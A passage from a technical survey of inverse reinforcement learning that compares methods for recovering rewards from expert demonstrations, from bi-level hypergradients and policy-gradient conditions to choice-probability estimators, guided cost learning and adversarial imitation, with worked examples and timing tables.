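3. Draw one trajectory from the expert's recordings and generate one with the new policy.
4. Move the weights by α times the difference between the two trajectories' discounted feature totals.

This resembles the small policy updates of Shani and colleagues. If the policy falls behind the reward, the difference in step 4 may point in the wrong direction. The proof shows that the policy keeps up because it improves faster than the reward changes. Under a fixed reward, each policy update multiplies the distance to the optimal action values by at most γ. Each reward step moves the optimal values by an amount proportional to its step size α. If γ = 0.9 and a reward step moves them by at most 0.01, the distance settles at no more than about 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. A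 smaller α reduces this distance. The policy update is fast without a tuned step size, so the user only has to choose one for the reward update.

For K rounds, Zeng and colleagues set the step size α in proportion to K^(−σ). The bound on the average squared gradient then has one term of order K^(−σ), from the policy's lag, and one of order K^(σ−1), from the slow progress of small steps. Setting σ = 1/2 balances them and gives a rate of 1/√K. Because this rate applies to the squared gradient, making the gradient ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For non-linear rewards, the algorithm reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best reward. For linear rewards, the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm approaches its maximum.

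The rate leaves out some large factors. One constant in the analysis contains √(SA)/(1−γ), which is 25,600 for the 128 × 128 grid with γ = 0.99. The bound also includes the error in the estimated action values, and running more rounds does not reduce this error.

Each round still includes a policy evaluation, and as in Shani and colleagues' method, each sweep takes at least as much computation as a sweep of value iteration. The method saves sweeps by starting from the previous estimate. If that estimate was within 1 of the true values and those values have since moved by 2, about 110 sweeps bring it back within 1. Starting from zero with values as large as 100 would take about 460. In large problems, the learner uses a neural network to estimate the action values from samples. Zeng and colleagues report better results than other methods on simulated robots in this setting, but their convergence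 proof does not cover the use of a neural network with sampled estimates.

### Differentiating through the inferred reward

Sometimes another optimisation depends on the inferred reward. For example, a robot crossing a pedestrian's path must infer where the pedestrian wants to go to plan its own route well. The robot's movements change what the pedestrian does, which changes the data for the inference. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two nested problems. The lower problem fits the pedestrian's reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood, while the upper problem adjusts the robot's parameters η to reduce the robot's loss f.

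A hypergradient is the derivative of the upper objective that takes into account how the lower solution responds. If L is the lower problem's loss, it equals

∇_η f − ∇²_ηθ L [∇²_θ L]⁻¹ ∇_θ f.

The second term measures how a change in the robot's parameters affects the inferred reward and, through it, the robot's result. The earlier methods don't need this term because they stop once they have fitted the reward.

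Mao and colleagues prove that computing the hypergradient directly takes time of order H² for a trajectory of H steps. The formulas add up H terms, and each contains an expectation over as many as H further steps. Their alternative, simultaneous perturbation, takes time of order H. It changes all the parameters at once by small random amounts and evaluates the function on both sides:

∂F/∂θᵢ ≈ [F(θ + pΔ) − F(θ − pΔ)] / (2pΔᵢ),

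where p is a small number and Δ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean zero, for example +1 or −1. The other parameters also affect the difference, but their contributions average out over many random draws. With 64 parameters, this takes two evaluations, compared with 128 for changing each parameter separately. The same method gives estimates of the second derivatives from differences of gradients.

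The algorithm still converges at a rate of 1/√K in the average squared hypergradient. In four simulated environments, it achieved final rewards within about 5% of those achieved by methods with access to the true rewards or to demonstrations based on them. The experiments compared rewards and success rates, but not how long the two ways of computing the hypergradient took.

The reduction from H² to H accounts only for trajectory length. Each evaluation at perturbed parameters also requires solving another forward problem to get a new policy for both agents. Mao and colleagues estimate the computation for this as the number of training epochs times H, and treat the number of epochs as a constant. For 100-step trajectories, simultaneous perturbation reduces computation by a factor of 100 by this count, but the extra forward problems cancel the reduction if each new policy takes more than about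 100 epochs to train.

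## Estimating a reward without solving the forward problem

The gradient methods in the previous section need new forward computation whenever the reward changes. However, the recordings come from the expert's policy, which is already optimal for the true reward. If an observer can estimate that policy, the conditions for optimality become equations or inequalities in which the reward is the main unknown. Ng and Russell's linear program works this way, but it requires the expert's action in every state. Later methods start from recordings instead, and several finish with one small optimisation.

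### Where the policy gradient is zero

Suppose the expert's policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as a driver's speed, and the reward is linear in its features. The value of the policy is then w·μ(θ). If the expert is optimal, no small change in θ increases this value, so its gradient is zero:

w₁∇μ₁(θ) + w₂∇μ₂(θ) + … + w_k∇μ_k(θ) = 0.

Each ∇μᵢ is the gradient of one feature expectation with respect to the policy parameters. It depends on the expert's policy but not on the weights, so an algorithm can compute it once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) chooses the weights that bring the weighted sum of these gradients closest to zero. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward.

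Take a driver whose only parameter is speed. A small increase in speed raises the progress feature at a rate of 2 and lowers the comfort feature at a rate of 1, so the two gradients are 2 and −1. The weights must satisfy

2w₁ − w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1,

which gives w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = 2/3. With equal weights, the driver would gain 0.5 per unit of extra speed and would therefore drive faster.

With more features and parameters, the problem becomes

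minimise wᵀGw subject to w ≥ 0 and Σwᵢ = 1,

where the entry of G in row i and column j is ∇μᵢ·∇μⱼ. For the driver, wᵀGw is (2w₁ − w₂)². This is a quadratic program with one variable per feature, so a gradient method can itself end in a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng solve a program of similar size after every forward solution. Here the algorithm solves it once, with no forward solution at all.

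Sometimes no permitted weights cancel the gradients. If the gradients were 2 and 1, the program would put all the weight on the second feature and leave a gradient of 1. Pirotta and Restelli interpret the resulting reward as the one that gives the expert the least incentive to change. They warn that if the remaining gradient is large, the best policy under that reward can be arbitrarily different from the expert's, and that what counts as large depends on the problem.

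The gradients can come from the expert's recordings alone:

∇μᵢ = E[(Σₜ ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)) · (Σₜ γᵗφᵢ(sₜ))].

The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the formula. The formula relies on random variation in the expert's actions. For example, if the driver made more progress on trips where he happened to go a little faster, the progress gradient is positive. A deterministic expert provides no such variation, so the user needs either a model of the environment or added noise.

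Suppose there are 100 recorded trajectories of 1,000 steps each on the 128 × 128 grid, and a policy with 64 parameters. Estimating the gradients of all 64 features takes about 1.3 × 10⁷ multiplications, and the quadratic program takes perhaps another 10⁷. One forward solution takes 2.6 × 10⁸ multiplications.

### How errors in the gradients affect the weights

Pirotta and Restelli also bound the error in the weights. If every gradient estimate is within ε of the truth, the recovered weights are within

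√(2(1 − √(1 − ε²/ρ²)))

of the expert's, where ρ is the radius of the largest ball that fits among the estimated gradients. For the driver, the gradients span the interval from −1 to 2, so ρ is 1.5, and errors of up to 0.15 move the weights by at most 0.10. If the gradients were 0.1 and −0.05, ρ would be 0.075. The same errors could then produce any weights at all.

The first experiments used linear-quadratic control, in which the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. In a five-dimensional problem with 1,000 trajectories, the linear-reward version of the method took about 1.7 seconds. A general version that also handles non-linear rewards took between 257 and 3,613 seconds, depending on how it estimated the gradient. Much of the speed comes from the linear reward, because the linear version only estimates one gradient per feature, whereas the general version runs an iterative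 optimiser with up to 500 evaluations of the objective.

The choice of gradient estimator also affected accuracy. In a two-dimensional problem, the general version made larger errors with 1,000 trajectories and a plain estimator than with ten trajectories and an estimator that subtracts a baseline to reduce noise.

In these tests, Pirotta and Restelli gave the algorithm the expert's policy parameters. When they instead fitted the policy to the recordings by maximum likelihood, the errors usually fell as the data grew. But with a policy built from five bell-shaped functions, one of the three gradient estimators did not improve even with 1,000 trajectories.

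They also tested the method on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert took a random action 10% of the time. With very few samples, the method's rewards led to shorter journeys than those of four competing methods, but with more samples it ranked in the middle. Its rewards favoured a slow approach to the goal. Getting a driving policy from the reward still required solving the forward problem once at the end.

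### When a zero gradient misleads

A zero gradient is necessary for an optimum but does not guarantee one. Let θ be the driver's speed, currently 1, and let the comfort feature be −θ. If the progress feature is 4θ − θ², the gradients at that speed are 2 for progress and −1 for comfort, and the recovered weights give a value of (2θ − θ²)/3, which is highest at θ = 1. If progress is θ² instead, the gradients and recovered weights are the same, but the value is (θ² − 2θ)/3, which is lowest at the driver's speed.

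The user can detect this by computing second derivatives, or by solving the forward problem once under the recovered reward and comparing the result with the expert's behavior. One such check takes far less computation than thirty rounds.

Constant rewards are a more common problem. In Abbeel and Ng's grid of 64 regions, the feature expectations always sum to 1/(1−γ). Their gradients therefore sum to zero, and equal weights solve the quadratic program whatever the expert does. Pirotta and Restelli remove constant and linearly dependent features before fitting. On this grid, that means dropping one region and measuring the other regions' rewards relative to its reward. Since the weights cannot be negative, the dropped region should have the lowest reward, but the user may not know which region that is.

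The solution may also be ambiguous if there are more reward features than policy parameters. For example, if a driver's policy has one parameter and the feature gradients are 2, −1 and −1, the weight on the first feature must be 1/3, but the remaining 2/3 can be divided between the other two features in any proportion.

### One Riccati equation and one least-squares fit

Control engineers apply the same idea to continuous motion, and call the problem inverse optimal control. Suppose an operator steers a cart along a line. Its position is x, its velocity is the control u, and the operator minimises the integral of c₁x² + c₂u². Optimality requires a function p(t), the costate, which measures how much the remaining cost would rise if someone nudged the cart at time t. The conditions are

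dp/dt + 2c₁x = 0 and 2c₂u + p = 0.

Eliminating p gives c₁x = c₂ du/dt. If the operator always chooses u = −2x, then du/dt = −2u = 4x, so c₁ = 4c₂. We can therefore find the ratio c₁/c₂ from the recording without computing an optimal path.

For general systems, *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) inserts the observed trajectory into these conditions, which are linear in the unknown cost weights and costate. A suboptimal expert violates the conditions slightly, so the method minimises the total squared violation over time. For any given starting values, this is a standard linear-quadratic control problem in the unknowns, with the costate's rate of change as the control.

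Solving one Riccati equation, the differential equation for the optimal cost of such a problem, gives a matrix P. The smallest total violation is then zᵀPz, where z holds the cost weights and the initial costate. A final least-squares fit, which the paper also calls a quadratic program, finds z with one cost weight fixed at 1 to exclude the zero solution.

Johnson and colleagues compared the method with their versions of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and Maximum Margin Planning, and with a two-level search that adjusts the costs until the predicted path matches the observed one. The three simulated systems were a linear one, a unicycle, and an elastic rod held at both ends. The table shows average seconds per trial, with the number of forward problems solved in brackets.

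| System | Two-level search | Abbeel and Ng | Maximum Margin Planning | Riccati method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 280 (129) | 68 (28) | 117 (48) | 4 (0) |
| Unicycle | 448 (133) | 63 (20) | 280 (100) | 2 (0) |
| Elastic rod | 95 (71) | 9 (5) | 15 (10) | 1 (0) |

On the linear system, each of the three older methods took between 2.2 and 2.4 seconds per forward problem. Almost all the variation in their running times came from the number of forward problems they solved.

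The new method recovered the cost weights to within 0.00004 on all three systems, while the two max-margin methods had errors between 0.17 and 0.97. Comparing weight errors is somewhat unfair to the max-margin methods, which are designed to match the expert's features and mostly did so closely. The conditions also favoured the new method, because it received perfect continuous recordings and the exact equations of motion, and the systems had no limits on states or controls. When an unknown term was added to the true cost, the new method kept its advantage only while that term was small. The experiments did not include noisy or sampled recordings, which matter because the method treats the observed trajectory as exact.

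### What choice probabilities reveal

An entropy-regularised expert's choice probabilities give the differences between action values directly. Since ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), any two actions satisfy

ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the expert switches to state 2 with probability 0.8 when in state 1, and stays with probability 0.8 when in state 2. In state 1, switching must then be worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than staying.

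Economists derive the same model from unobserved shocks. The agent always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random term that the observer cannot see. If these terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are those of an entropy-regularised expert. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study when a bus operator replaces its engines. His nested fixed-point method searches over reward parameters and runs soft value iteration to convergence for each candidate it tries.

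In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. They estimate the expert's choice probabilities π̂ directly from the data, for example by counting, and assume that the agent follows π̂ after the current action. The action values then have the form

Q(s, a) = w·M(s, a) + h(s, a).

M(s, a) holds the feature expectations after taking action a in state s and following π̂ from then on. The term h(s, a) is the expected discounted bonus for randomness along the way. Neither depends on w, so the algorithm computes both once. Finding the weights w is then an ordinary classification problem, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(w·M + h).

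For the two-state example, let the reward be w in state 2 and zero in state 1. The expert moves to state 2 with probability 0.8 from either state, so switching from state 1 differs from staying there only by one extra visit to state 2 at the next step. That visit is worth 0.9w, and the bonuses cancel. Setting 0.9w = 1.39 gives w = 1.54.

Arora and Doshi describe a related 2012 method, SCIRL, which also uses the feature expectations after each action as inputs to a classifier and takes the classifier's weights as the reward weights. Pirotta and Restelli point out that SCIRL assumes a deterministic expert and needs either extra data or heuristics for actions the expert never tried.

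### The operation counts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) lists the operations in each method. The nested fixed-point method has to run value iteration and compute the state visits under the new policy at every gradient step. The method that uses estimated choice probabilities inverts one matrix to get a table of future visits, and each gradient step then takes only matrix multiplications. The paper times both methods on a mountain car problem with 10,000 states and on Objectworld, a 64 × 64 grid of coloured objects, where the reward is a neural network.

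| Seconds | Nested fixed point | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: preparation | 9 | 38 |
| Mountain car: one gradient step | 115 | 1.8 |
| Mountain car: whole run | 4,196 | 194 |
| Objectworld: preparation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Objectworld: one gradient step | 5.1 | 0.14 |
| Objectworld: whole run | 10,699 | 104 |

On mountain car, each step of the faster method was 62 times as fast as a step of the nested method, but the whole run was only 22 times as fast. Judging from the timings, this is because the faster method took more steps, about 85 compared with 37. On Objectworld it seems to have needed fewer steps than the nested method, and the whole run was 103 times as fast. Sanghvi and colleagues say that the number of reward updates is usually in the thousands, which fits the nested method on Objectworld but not on mountain car.

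The table of future visits is a poor choice for the 128 × 128 grid because it would have 1.07 × 10⁹ entries, and multiplying by it once would take four times as many multiplications as a sparse forward solution. With a linear reward, the algorithm needs only M and h, which take 65 policy evaluations, or about 4.2 × 10⁹ multiplications. This is about as many as eight steps of the maximum-entropy gradient use. After that, each step of the algorithm takes at most about 10⁷ multiplications, compared with 5.2 × 10⁸ for a maximum-entropy step.

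These savings depend on a good estimate of the expert's policy. In a grid with three features, for path, obstacle and goal, the nested method did well with a few trajectories because it needs only the expert's feature totals, while the choice-probability method did badly until it had more data. When each state had its own feature, both methods needed about 400 trajectories, so the nested method's extra computation brought no advantage. In a test of a repeated version of the choice-probability method, removing the policy estimates along the diagonal corridor did no harm, but removing them for every state below the corridor made the reward impossible to recover.

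The repeated version, by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira, replaces π̂ with the fitted policy and estimates the reward again. It converges to the nested fixed-point solution if the initial estimate is close enough. In Sanghvi and colleagues' experiments, the policy stopped changing after three repetitions. The whole run took 589 seconds on mountain car and 341 on Objectworld, still far less time than the nested method took.

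### Learning action values instead of rewards

*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the inner loop by changing the unknown from the reward to the action values. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one soft action-value function Q, and the reward is easy to compute from it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The best policy for this reward is proportional to exp(Q), and V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). An algorithm that searches over Q can therefore always compute the matching policy directly from Q, whereas one that searches over R has to solve a forward problem to find it.

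The likelihood from the previous section is the expert's expected total reward minus the value of the starting state. Writing R in terms of Q turns this into the discounted sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), the log-probability of each expert action. If nothing restricts the reward, learning Q is therefore the same as fitting a classifier to the expert's actions, and the transitions have no effect. They matter once the objective also penalises large rewards, because R includes the value of the next state.

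The same relation gives a language model an implied reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the longer text, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. A language model gives each possible token a score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score, so the scores can serve as Q. If a token has a score of 5.0 and V at the next position is 4.2, its reward is 0.8 with γ = 1. The rewards of all the tokens in a recorded text can be computed in one pass, without generating any text.

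These rewards are not unique. Adding 3 to every score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the rewards at that position by 3 and lowers the reward of the token before it by 3. This is potential shaping again, and fitting the expert's choices cannot determine which of these rewards are the true ones.

### Classification followed by regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the simplest reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert, the logarithm of the expert's policy. If R(s, a) = ln π(a|s), the exponentials of the rewards in each state sum to 1 over the actions. A value function V that is zero everywhere then satisfies the soft value equation, and the resulting policy is π. A classifier that predicts the expert's actions is therefore enough to give a valid reward.

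This reward already ranks policies correctly if the environment and discount factor stay the same. In the two-state example, the expert's usual action earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the other action earns ln 0.2 = −1.61. An agent that starts in state 2 and stays there collects −2.23 in total, while one that alternates between the states collects −9.53, a difference of 7.30. With the earlier reward of 1.54 in state 2, the totals are 15.40 and 8.11, which also differ by 7.30.

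To select one reward from all those that fit, the user supplies a normalisation. It consists of a reference policy ν and a function g, and requires the average reward under ν to equal g(s) in every state. A common choice puts all of ν on one anchor action with a known reward, such as doing nothing for a reward of zero. The method, called GenPQR, then solves

Q(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from ν,

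and sets R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b ν(b|s)Q(s, b) + g(s). The equation for Q evaluates a fixed policy, so it is linear and involves no search for the best action. The standard way to solve it from data is to fit a regression to the right-hand side, insert the result, and repeat.

Suppose staying is the anchor action in the two-state example, with a reward of zero in both states. Then Q(1, stay) = 10 ln 0.2 = −16.09 and Q(1, switch) = ln 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 ln 0.8 = −2.23. Switching from state 1 therefore has a reward of 13.86, and the same calculation gives a reward of −13.86 for switching back. This reward function is very different from one that gives 1.54 for being in state 2, but both produce the same behaviour.

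The two rewards predict different behaviour if the environment changes. Suppose a locked door keeps the agent in state 1 whatever it does. Under the anchored reward, the agent tries to switch almost every time, because each attempt still earns 13.86. Under a reward that depends only on the state, the agent has no preference and tries half the time. A wrong normalisation therefore leads to wrong predictions about new environments.

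### How many regressions, and how much coverage

"A few regressions" is accurate only for short horizons. As in value iteration, each regression multiplies the error by γ, so reducing it to 1% of its initial size takes 44 regressions when γ = 0.9 and 458 when γ = 0.99. The paper suggests replacing each full fit with one or a few gradient steps, or using other policy-evaluation methods such as temporal-difference learning. With any of these methods, the computation happens once instead of once per reward.

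The data requirements are stricter. The expert must take every action with positive probability in every state, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, and the estimates become unstable for actions the expert rarely takes. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio of the reference policy's action probabilities to the expert's. If the expert takes the anchor action only 5% of the time, that ratio is 20. Reaching the same error bound as with a ratio of 1 then requires about 400 times as many transitions, because the statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

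The recordings must also cover the states that the reference policy would reach. If the anchor action is to keep the old bus engine, for example, the reference policy reaches mileages at which any real operator would have replaced it. A regression can still produce values for those states, but no data support them. If the regression model cannot represent the true values, the resulting error also grows with the horizon, by a factor of up to about 1/(1−γ).

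The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that requires an anchor action and learns mainly from transitions in which the expert took it. With 200 trajectories and few anchor actions, GenPQR reduced the mean squared error of the reward from 2.60 to 0.91 and took about 30% less time. With 2,500 trajectories and more frequent anchor actions, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

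In the tests that varied the number of trajectories, both methods used the same policy estimate from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. The timings therefore don't measure how much computation GenPQR saves over methods that solve forward problems. All the tests were simulations with a correct anchor reward.

Another experiment replaced the anchor with outcome data, a separate set of trajectories that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. Averaging the rewards in each state gives g, and the expert's own policy serves as ν, so the ratio of action probabilities is 1. With 5,000 of these trajectories and 20 possible actions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor.

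An economist who estimates a reward also needs to know how uncertain the resulting conclusions are. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to construct confidence intervals for quantities such as the value of a proposed policy. The method treats ln π as the reward, estimates the quantity with flexible machine-learning models, and adds a correction that removes the leading bias from errors in those models. The correction requires more estimation but no search over rewards. The method's guarantee requires every action probability to stay above some positive minimum, so the intervals are least reliable for an expert who almost always makes the same choice.

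## Making the forward problem cheaper in large environments

Methods that skip the forward problem need recordings that show the expert's choices in detail, including actions the expert seldom takes. A robotics lab with thirty demonstrations on a seven-joint arm lacks such recordings, and the arm has too many states for value iteration on a grid. For problems like this, researchers have solved only part of the forward problem, restricting the computation to the neighbourhood of each demonstration, a sample of trajectories, states the expert visited, or the first few steps of each plan.

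### A second-order approximation around each demonstration

In the maximum-entropy model, most of the computation goes into the normaliser Z, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths. For a robot arm controlled by continuous torques, Z is an integral over every possible sequence of torques. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate this integral using only the shape of the reward near the demonstration.

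Let u be the demonstrated sequence of actions, with n numbers in total, and r(u) its total reward. Let g be the gradient of r at u, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Near u, the reward of another sequence ũ is approximately

r(u) + g·(ũ − u) + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u).

The integral of the exponential of a quadratic has a closed form, so the log-probability of the demonstration becomes

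½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln det(−H) − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term penalises any remaining slope at the demonstration, and the second favours rewards with a steep peak there.

Suppose an operator sets a single lever to u, and the reward is −(c/2)(u − m)². The formula gives −½c(u − m)² + ½ ln c − 0.92. If three demonstrations set the lever to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the best-fitting reward peaks at m = 1 and has a steepness of c = 150, the reciprocal of the average squared deviation from m. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

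Methods that only look for a zero gradient can return a reward under which the expert's behaviour is the worst choice nearby. Using the Hessian also avoids this problem. At such a minimum, the determinant of −H can be negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore start the search with an artificial feature that makes every demonstration a local maximum of the reward, then gradually reduce the feature's weight to zero.

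Evaluating the formula takes time cubic in n. A three-joint arm that moves for 1,000 steps has 3,000 torques, so the evaluation needs on the order of 2.7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. Levine and Koltun make the time linear in the number of steps by treating the dynamics as linear around the demonstration. The large matrix then splits into small blocks, one set per step, which reduces the total to perhaps a few million multiplications. This arm's state has six quantities, the same number as for the arm in the opening section, whose grid had 4.4 × 10¹² states.

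In simulations, the method's computing time rose only gradually as the arm grew from two links to eight, or from 4 to 16 state variables, and the quality of the recovered reward hardly changed. A grid-based maximum-entropy method could not handle more than two links.

### What the approximation leaves out

Suppose the reward has a second peak at a lever setting far from 1, equally steep but 3 units higher. The exact model gives the operator's peak a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. The probability that three demonstrations all fall there is about 1 in 10,000, so observing them would be strong evidence against this reward. The local formula scores the reward as highly as if the second peak did not exist. An agent that optimises the recovered reward might then move the lever to the second setting.

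Ignoring distant alternatives to a demonstrated path helps when the expert ignored them too. For example, a skilled driver may take every bend perfectly on a route that is much too long. Levine and Koltun tested this on a navigation task with up to 64 demonstrations, each better than nearby paths but not the best overall. Their method converged to the correct policy, while the grid-based method did not, because it relies on the assumption that the expert considered every path. If the expert's path is the best overall, ignoring distant alternatives discards useful information, so the method may need more demonstrations.

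They also fitted rewards to people driving a simulated car in three styles. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with the person's 158.2. The learned tailgater matched less well, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the person's 115.3.

The method requires known, deterministic dynamics, a fixed number of steps, and features that change smoothly with the state. It works poorly with a penalty that jumps at the moment of collision, for example.

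### Estimating the normaliser from samples

When nobody has a model of the dynamics, a robot can still try things out. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the normaliser from trajectories that the robot produces. They work with costs instead of rewards. If q(τ) is the probability with which the current controller produces trajectory τ, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)

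for M sampled trajectories. Dividing by q corrects for the controller's habits, since a trajectory it rarely produces counts for more when it does occur. This technique is importance sampling.

In the earlier map example, with six cells of road or four of grass at a cost of 1 each, the true normaliser is e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴ = 0.0208. Suppose the controller takes the road 90% of the time. A road sample contributes e⁻⁶/0.9 = 0.0028 and a grass sample e⁻⁴/0.1 = 0.183, so nine road samples and one grass sample average to the true value. But 35% of the time, ten samples include no grass route, and the estimate is 0.0028. The samples' average features then also equal the expert's, so the gradient is zero and the learner keeps the wrong costs.

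The ideal controller would produce each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Every sample would then contribute the same amount, and one would be enough. But this controller is the maximum-entropy solution to the forward problem for the current cost. Finn and colleagues therefore approach it gradually. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

1. Run the current controller a few times and add the trajectories to a growing collection.
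2. Update the cost with gradient steps, using the whole collection and the demonstrations.
3. Improve the controller under the new cost, but only within a limit on how far its distribution of trajectories may move.

The limit in step 3 prevents the controller from optimising fully against a poor early estimate of the cost. Single-loop methods, such as Zeng and colleagues', rely on similar partial updates. Finn and colleagues also had to include the demonstrations among the samples used to estimate the normaliser, Z. Otherwise, the learner could often lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, because nothing in the estimate of Z offset the change.

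They tested the algorithm on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, using a neural network as the cost function. In one task the robot placed a plate in a dish rack, and in the other it poured almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. They compared the algorithm with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the normaliser from a fixed set of samples.

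| Success rate | Fixed samples | Guided: controller trained with the cost | Guided: new controller trained on the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Learning the cost function for the dish-rack task took 90 samples with the guided method and 100 with the fixed one. These counts exclude the samples used to train a new controller on a finished cost function.

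The approximation can produce a cost function that is hard to reuse. In the pouring experiments, the controller trained alongside the cost function usually succeeded, but the cost function alone was often not good enough to train another controller. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex motions, learned cost functions tend to account for the demonstrations only in regions where the controller has collected samples. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost function. This is acceptable for someone who wants a working robot, but not for someone who wants to know what the expert was optimising.

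### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, has a similar structure. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner receives reward for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert. In one version, if the classifier gives an action an 80% chance of being the expert's, the learner receives a reward of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the learner, so no round has to solve the forward problem completely.

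If the learner matches the expert, the best possible classifier gives every action a 50% chance of having come from the expert, and therefore a reward of ln 1 = 0. The method can thus produce a good policy without a useful reward. Training can also be unstable, because each update to the learner or the classifier changes the problem the other has to solve.

Recent work applies the approach to language models that reason step by step. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model on expert answers that no program can check for correctness. A critic learns to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's, and both learn by reinforcement learning. The method needs no answer checker, but it trains two models instead of one. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the learned reward after training and uses it to rank candidate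 answers and find the steps where the reasoning goes wrong.

### Learning from very few trajectories

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, also replace the normaliser with a sum over a few trajectories, but they choose these with an optimal control solver. The solver finds a locally best trajectory for given costs, which takes far less computation than finding a policy for every state. The probability of the demonstration among K other trajectories is

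1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−w·(Φᵢ − Φ*))),

where Φᵢ holds the feature totals of trajectory i and Φ* those of the demonstration. A trajectory that costs 5 more than the demonstration contributes e⁻⁵, or 0.007, to the sum. Trajectories that are already much too expensive therefore hardly matter, and in the main experiments the method keeps only the latest one.

A step that makes the demonstration more probable among so few alternatives may still lead to worse behaviour, so the method solves the control problem under the proposed weights before accepting them. If the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in either features or cost, the method keeps the step. Otherwise it divides the step by four and tries again, up to ten times. Each attempt requires another run of the solver.

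In the largest test, a simulated seven-joint arm reached for a target among four boxes. The cost function had 37 features and was learned from one demonstration. The two competing methods start with 20 noisy variations of that demonstration. PI²-IRL uses only these, while IS-IRL adds trajectories from the solver and keeps them all.

| | Minimal observations | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 14 | 55 | 20 |
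| Time | 22 s | 51 s | 100 s |
| True cost of resulting motion (best possible: 76,000) | 86,000 | 89,000 | 3,227,000 |

The arm hardly moved with PI²-IRL, which learns from noisy copies of a successful motion. Those copies do not show what happens when the arm hits a box, but the solver's early attempts went straight through the boxes and so revealed which costs were missing.

The count of 14 trajectories excludes those from rejected steps, but the running time includes them. On three smaller tasks with a moving point, the new method took 10 to 22 seconds and PI²-IRL took 4 to 10, but the costs PI²-IRL learned did not keep the point away from the obstacles.

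The recovered costs were less accurate when Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the target. The arm still reached the target, at a true cost of about 3.7 million, compared with 1.8 million for the best trajectory under the true costs. However, the best trajectory hit the obstacles and the learned one did not, so the true costs are a questionable standard here. The tests were also favourable to the method, because the same solver produced the demonstration from costs that the 37 features could represent exactly.

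### Starting from the expert's states

A learner without a model of the environment has to search for the reward. In bad cases this search takes exponentially many steps, and an inverse method repeats it in every round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a tree. The agent starts at the root and chooses left or right at each of T steps, so there are 2ᵀ possible end points, or leaves. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. If the learner always starts at the root, it can only find the rewarded leaf by trying leaves one after another.

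Suppose the learner can start from any state the expert visited. It begins just before the expert's last choice, tries both actions and keeps the better one. Next it starts one step earlier, tries both actions, and each time follows the actions it has already chosen until the end. Working backwards to the root takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = T(T + 1) steps.

| Length of episode | Leaves to search from the root | Steps with restarts |
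|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 420 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2,550 |

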